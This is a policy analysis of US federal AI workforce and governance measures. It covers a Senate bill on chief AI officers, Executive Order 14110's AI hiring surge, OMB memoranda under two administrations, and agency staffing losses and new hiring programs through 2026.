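Paul opposed the bill in committee on 26 July 2023. He feared that President Biden would fill the posts with "the same people who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He offered an amendment to end the arrangement after two years unless Congress renewed it, fund it with money the administration already had, and require yearly training for the officers on the risks of censorship and surveillance.

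Peters helped defeat the amendment but offered to keep working on the training. He had accepted similar content in the AI Leadership Training Act two months earlier. He replied that expiry after two years was too soon and that he had already agreed to cut the period from ten years to a little over five.

The censorship objection was weak because the bill covered agencies' own use of AI and gave the officers no authority over what people post online. Surveillance was a fairer concern, since an agency can use AI to monitor the public, and an officer with a duty to promote AI might encourage such monitoring. Peters had the better argument on timing, because GAO's first assessment of the officers was due two years after enactment, about when Paul's deadline would have arrived.

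The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 2, according to Akin's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Advances Bill to Oversee Agencies' Promotion of AI* (2023). It filed its written report more than 13 months later, on 10 September 2024, which put the bill on the Senate calendar. In June 2024, Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, had introduced a House companion, H.R. 8756 (2024), whose provisions on the officers and the council closely followed the Senate substitute. Neither chamber held a floor vote, and both bills lapsed in January 2025. Paul, the bill's leading critic, became committee chairman that year, so a new Senate version would have had to go through a committee he led.

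### Whether agencies needed the bill

Most of what Connolly and Garbarino's version required already existed when they introduced it. Executive Order 14110 had called for chief AI officers in October 2023, three months after the committee vote. OMB memorandum M-24-10 set out their duties in March 2024, and the deadline for the 24 largest agencies to name them passed about two weeks before Connolly and Garbarino introduced the House bill. An OMB official told MeriTalk that the council had been meeting for six months.

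The memorandum also required AI governance boards at the largest agencies, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice chair. Under the bill, the AI officer would have chaired a board that might include the agency's deputy head, who would normally outrank them. The memorandum's design is stronger in this respect because a deputy secretary is better able to settle a dispute between the budget office and the lawyers.

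MeriTalk described the bill as extending chief AI officers from the 24 largest agencies to all agencies. The gain may have been small, because the Federal Trade Commission, which is not one of the 24, has had a chief AI officer since 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

The bill's supporters wanted to make the arrangement permanent because a later administration can withdraw a memorandum. But when the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, it kept the chief AI officers and required OMB to convene a council within 90 days. The posts survived a change of party without a statute, which is good evidence that agencies did not need the bill to create or keep them.

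OMB's decision to keep the officers is weaker evidence that they will last, because the AI in Government Act does not require OMB's guidance to include them. Under M-25-21, the council will end five years after its creation unless the OMB director extends it. The committee substitute would have offered only a little more certainty, because it too would have expired after about five years if OMB had met its deadline.

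A statute would also have given Congress a list of who held the jobs and an audit of how well they worked. GovCIO Media's roster, updated in October 2026, suggests that both would be useful. Of the 25 departments and agencies covered, the outlet could not identify an officer at six, including Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, and another seven had acting officers. Those six may have had officers, since the outlet relied heavily on agency websites and LinkedIn profiles. But the public should be able to find out who is responsible for AI at the Justice Department without searching LinkedIn. The bill would have fixed this only briefly, because it required agencies to notify Congress once, within 60 days of enactment, and not each time the officer changed.

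Many of the officers also have another demanding job. At Commerce and Labor, the chief AI officer is also the chief information officer, and at Agriculture, the chief AI officer is also the chief data officer. The second job gives the officer some control over systems and data, but it leaves less time for AI. It may also mean that the same official wants a new system and judges its risks. The substitute would have allowed these combinations as long as the agency described the officer's other duties to Congress.

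The responsible official's title now varies by agency. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission now have chief SI officers, while the Department of Labor still has a chief AI officer.

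## The case for hiring by executive order, and what the laws added

Congress took more than two years to pass the AI in Government Act, and by October 2023 OPM was more than a year late on most of its duties under it. The case for an executive order was that older civil service law already allowed faster hiring, so officials mainly needed instructions and deadlines, which President Biden could give without waiting for Congress. OPM could permit direct hiring and temporary appointments, agencies could offer extra pay within existing limits, and the Competitive Service Act of 2015 let agencies share lists of qualified applicants.

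The case for hiring by executive order is strong on speed but weaker on funding and pay, because a president can't appropriate money or lift a pay cap that Congress has set.

### What section 10.2 ordered

Section 10.2 of Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), counted its deadlines from 30 October 2023:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 14 Dec 2023 | White House offices choose priority areas for AI staff and convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force; existing technology fellowships start recruiting |
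| 29 Dec 2023 | OPM reviews the need for direct hiring and considers temporary appointments |
| 28 Jan 2024 | OPM coordinates a pooled hiring action |
| 27 Feb 2024 | OPM issues guidance on pay incentives |
| 27 Apr 2024 | Task force reports to the president; OPM issues a skills-based hiring policy and sets up a working group of recruiters and technical experts |
| 29 Oct 2024 | OPM updates the qualifications for senior executives, where appropriate |
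| No date | Agencies use all appropriate hiring authorities and expand AI training |

The task force brought together OPM, GSA, the White House personnel office and the councils of agency personnel and data chiefs to speed up and track AI hiring. It first met on 17 November 2023, almost a month early.

The order directed OPM to consider direct hiring in information technology, computer science, computer engineering and program analysis. OPM approved it for AI jobs in those occupations and added data science and operations research. OPM also let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years, with adjusted qualifications, to staff the order's projects.

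In a pooled hiring action, one announcement serves several agencies. Technical experts help test the applicants once, and each agency can choose from the same list. Pooling helps most when agencies want similar people, and OPM used it to hire data scientists. The pay guidance was more limited because it only explained incentives that agencies could already offer.

The training provision applied to far more staff than the buyers covered by the AI Training Act. It required every agency head to provide or expand AI training for employees, managers and leaders, including those in legal, regulatory and policy work.

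GAO checked 13 of the order's management and talent requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, seven of them about talent, and found that agencies had fully met all 13. OPM, which had missed every deadline in section 105 of the AI in Government Act, met all four of its requirements under the order. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the order's favor, because an instruction to "consider" something is easy to follow, while a study of AI work across 29 occupations takes more than 60 days. But the order also had the support of a White House task force that met weekly at first, and section 105 had no similar support.

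### Where the laws and the order overlapped

Section 10 of the order cites the Advancing American AI Act twice. It doesn't mention the AI in Government Act or the AI Training Act, although it covers much of the same ground. Agencies made most of those connections later:

| Subject | Duty already in statute | What the order added | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of AI uses | Advancing American AI Act | Yearly OMB instructions, with more on risk | Cited in the order |
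| AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act | New deadline for contract safeguards | Cited in the order |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | AI in Government Act, section 104 | New deadline, chief AI officers, risk rules | Not cited in section 10; OMB later cited both |
| AI skills | AI in Government Act, section 105 | Skills-based hiring policy; review of civil engineers' AI skills | OPM later tied its work to both |
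| Job classification | AI in Government Act, section 105 | No direct equivalent | OPM later tied its guidance to both |
| Headcount and forecasts | AI in Government Act, section 105 | Tracking of new hires only | None |
| Training | AI Training Act, for buyers | Training across the workforce | Not cited in section 10; the task force later cited both |
| Direct hiring, temporary appointments, pooled hiring, pay guidance | None in these acts | Reviews, grants and guidance within 60 to 120 days | New |
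| Talent task force | None | Set up within 45 days | New |

In a spring 2024 notice to agencies, OPM said its competency model and classification guidance supported the order and responded to the Act. OPM had begun the competency work before the order existed, so credit for starting it belongs to the Act, but the order probably helped OPM finish. All of the spring guidance appeared within days of the order's April deadline.

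By that November, OPM (2024) presented its whole AI program, including direct hiring, as support for both. This overstated the Act's role, since the Act doesn't mention direct hiring.

### The guidance that was two and a half years late

Section 104 of the AI in Government Act required OMB to publish draft guidance on agencies' use of AI by 25 June 2021 and the final version by 23 September 2021. OMB missed both deadlines, which also held up the plans that agencies had to write for following the guidance.

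The executive order probably explains the timing of OMB's memorandum better than the statute does. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue it. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed the order, and the final memorandum on 28 March 2024, the day of the deadline.

The Act did affect what the memorandum could do. The order's definition of an agency left out independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), covered them because the Act's definition included them. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, also relied on the Act to require agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036.

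The Act also gave OMB a legal basis for acting. When one commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI that did not comply with OMB's risk rules, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act.

In May 2024, GAO found that OMB had done most of what section 104 required but had not given agencies a template for their plans.

### What the surge produced

The first detailed results are in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), sent to President Biden on 26 April, a day before the deadline. From 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024, agencies reported hiring more than 150 people directly. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, senior technologists on one-year placements, added 21. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, added one. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year program for people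 early in their careers, had not added anyone yet but expected 52 by the end of August.

That makes at least 172 hires in five months. In July the White House put the total at more than 200, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In November, OPM reported more than 250 "AI practitioners" in the surge's first year.

If these totals count the same kinds of jobs, hiring slowed from about 34 people a month to about 11. The three fellowship programs had planned 72 hires between April and August, which would account for nearly all of the later increase. OPM may instead have counted fewer kinds of jobs in November, since "AI practitioners" sounds narrower than the task force's category.

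The target is also unclear. In April, the task force said agencies planned to hire over 500 *additional* people by the end of fiscal 2025, but by July the White House was describing 200 hires as nearly halfway to a goal of 500.

The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included privacy lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters as well as people who build models. The 250 people it counted were therefore not all machine-learning engineers, though the other roles may well be necessary. Agencies supplied their own numbers, and the totals count hires without subtracting departures. The totals also exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 9,000 such people by fiscal 2025, many times the civilian target.

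Applications rose much faster than hires. The Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI or related expertise. Across the surge, applications rose about 288 percent from earlier periods. A lack of applicants was evidently not the main obstacle, although the task force doesn't say how many were qualified.

The Department of Homeland Security was using direct hiring to recruit 50 people for a new AI Corps. But only about 30 percent of the job announcements used direct hiring, so it can't explain the whole result. In a meeting summary, OPM noted that most agencies were concentrating their recruitment on the chief AI officer the order required and a core of advisory and technical staff. Some of the demand for AI staff therefore came from the order's requirements.

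Tamburrino, a former Defense Department personnel chief, told Government Executive (2024) that the hiring numbers mattered less than the improved process, which agencies could keep using. That is a fair defense of a small first-year total, but by that reasoning the surge's value depends on whether the process lasted.

These figures can't separate the order's effect from that of the laws. The 172 early hires came before OPM issued its classification guidance on 29 April 2024, so the guidance can't have caused them. This is only weak evidence for the order's effect, because the task force gave no count of AI hires for the months before October 2023. Some of the 172 might have joined anyway. The task force noted that technology companies were cutting trust and safety staff, which would have made government jobs more attractive. A fair test would compare monthly hires before and after the order,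 using one definition of an AI hire and recording the hiring authority for each appointment.

### What the task force needed from Congress

The April report is also the best evidence that executive action had limits. Agencies said they needed more than 350 people beyond their planned hires to meet current needs. A small survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies found that about half lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. New specialists without those tools would have had trouble doing their jobs.

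The task force urged Congress to fund the president's fiscal 2025 budget requests. The requests included $70 million for responsible AI work and chief AI officers, $20 million for AI and technology staff at the Digital Service, $8 million for digital teams at 11 agencies and $5 million for a central recruiting effort at OPM. The task force also wanted Congress to lift a cap on the GSA fund that supports the fellowship programs. The cap limited the programs' growth even when other agencies were willing to pay.

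OPM had sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates, student loan repayments and pay for the most specialized positions. The proposal would also have created a new incentive for critical skills and let agencies pay larger retention bonuses without asking OPM each time. The task force also proposed government scholarships for AI students who would then work for federal agencies. A president could ask for all of this, but much of it required new legislation or funding.

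### What outlasted the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it took effect. The revocation removed the legal basis for the task force and its reports. It also ended agencies' duty to use every suitable hiring authority and to train staff outside the fields covered by statute. It did not by itself cancel the direct-hire authority, which OPM had granted under its own powers. OPM could still withdraw that authority.

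The laws still required OPM to create or update an occupational series, OMB to provide yearly training for buyers and keep its AI guidance current, and agencies to list their uses of AI. When President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced the Biden memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), he acknowledged that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". He kept the compliance plans through 2036 and directed agencies to the annual training under the AI Training Act.

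The hiring language became softer. Under the order, agencies "shall" use all appropriate hiring authorities. Under Vought's memorandum, they are "strongly encouraged" to recruit and keep technical staff, and they "should" track their needs. The 24 largest agencies must still explain in their AI strategies how they will recruit and train people, but they can meet that requirement without filling any positions.

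Statutes can also expire. Section 103 of the AI in Government Act created an AI Center of Excellence at GSA to bring together agencies and outside experts, publish information about federal AI projects and advise on purchases. The center was meant to use existing GSA staff and borrowed employees where possible. GSA set up the center, but section 103 expired on 27 December 2025.

That ended the duty to run the center but did not forbid GSA to continue the work, so since December 2025 GSA has been free to decide whether to keep the center open. A separate law in the U.S. Code, which lasts until 3 December 2027, authorizes GSA to help agencies modernize their technology, lists AI as a possible focus and lets GSA charge for the service.

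### Staff losses since 2025

The surge hired few people compared with the number who left afterward. Nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major agencies in 2025, while those agencies hired about 127,000, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). By January 2026, their combined workforce was almost 256,000 smaller than in December 2024, a drop of more than 11 percent.

OPM lost a much larger share. GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) found that the agency's headcount fell by 1,052, or 35 percent, between December 2024 and March 2026. Most of those who left took the government's deferred resignation offer. More than half had at least 11 years of service, so OPM lost many people who knew how its hiring rules worked in practice. Staffing at its Workforce Policy and Innovation office fell by 45 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2026. GAO could not assess how the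 losses affected OPM's work because OPM provided none of the requested documents and declined to meet.

The evidence on AI teams is less direct. President Trump renamed the U.S. Digital Service the U.S. DOGE Service on his first day back in office and gave it a new mission under his cost-cutting drive. In February 2025 he ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows program, which some agencies had used to fill AI jobs. Recent hires were also easier to dismiss because employees on probation have weaker job protections. At OPM, 60 percent of the departing employees under 30 were still on probation.

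These changes make it likely that some of the surge's hires left, but they don't show how many. OPM could answer that by publishing the headcount that section 105 required and then repeating the count.

### The US Tech Force and the new bills

In December 2025, the administration began its own hiring drive, the US Tech Force, to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists with AI skills, about four times the number OPM reported for the surge's first year. OPM leads the program with more than a dozen partner companies, including Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025).

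The Tech Force focuses on people early in their careers, as does the Digital Corps, which the 2024 task force had wanted to make permanent. Both programs depend on experienced staff to supervise the newcomers, and agencies had just lost many of those staff. The companies' role is another concern, because some of them sell technology to the agencies that will employ the recruits. And because the Tech Force is another executive program, a later administration could drop it as easily as this one dropped the surge.

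Congress could make hiring methods harder to cancel by writing them into law. It did this for some methods in December 2024 with the Chance to Compete Act, which pushes agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on their self-ratings. Two pending bills, the AI Talent Act (introduced in December 2025) and the Keep Federal Tech Talent Act, would add more methods. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

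The obvious objection to such bills is that agencies already have many of the methods and don't always use them. A statute would protect the methods from the next revocation, but OPM's record on section 105 suggests that an agency can leave a legal duty unmet for years when it comes without money or a penalty. In January 2026, the Partnership for Public Service asked Congress for both legal authority and funding to rebuild the government's supply of technical staff. The funding is at least as important, because with authority alone, agencies would still be recruiting engineers under the budget limits the task force described in 2024.
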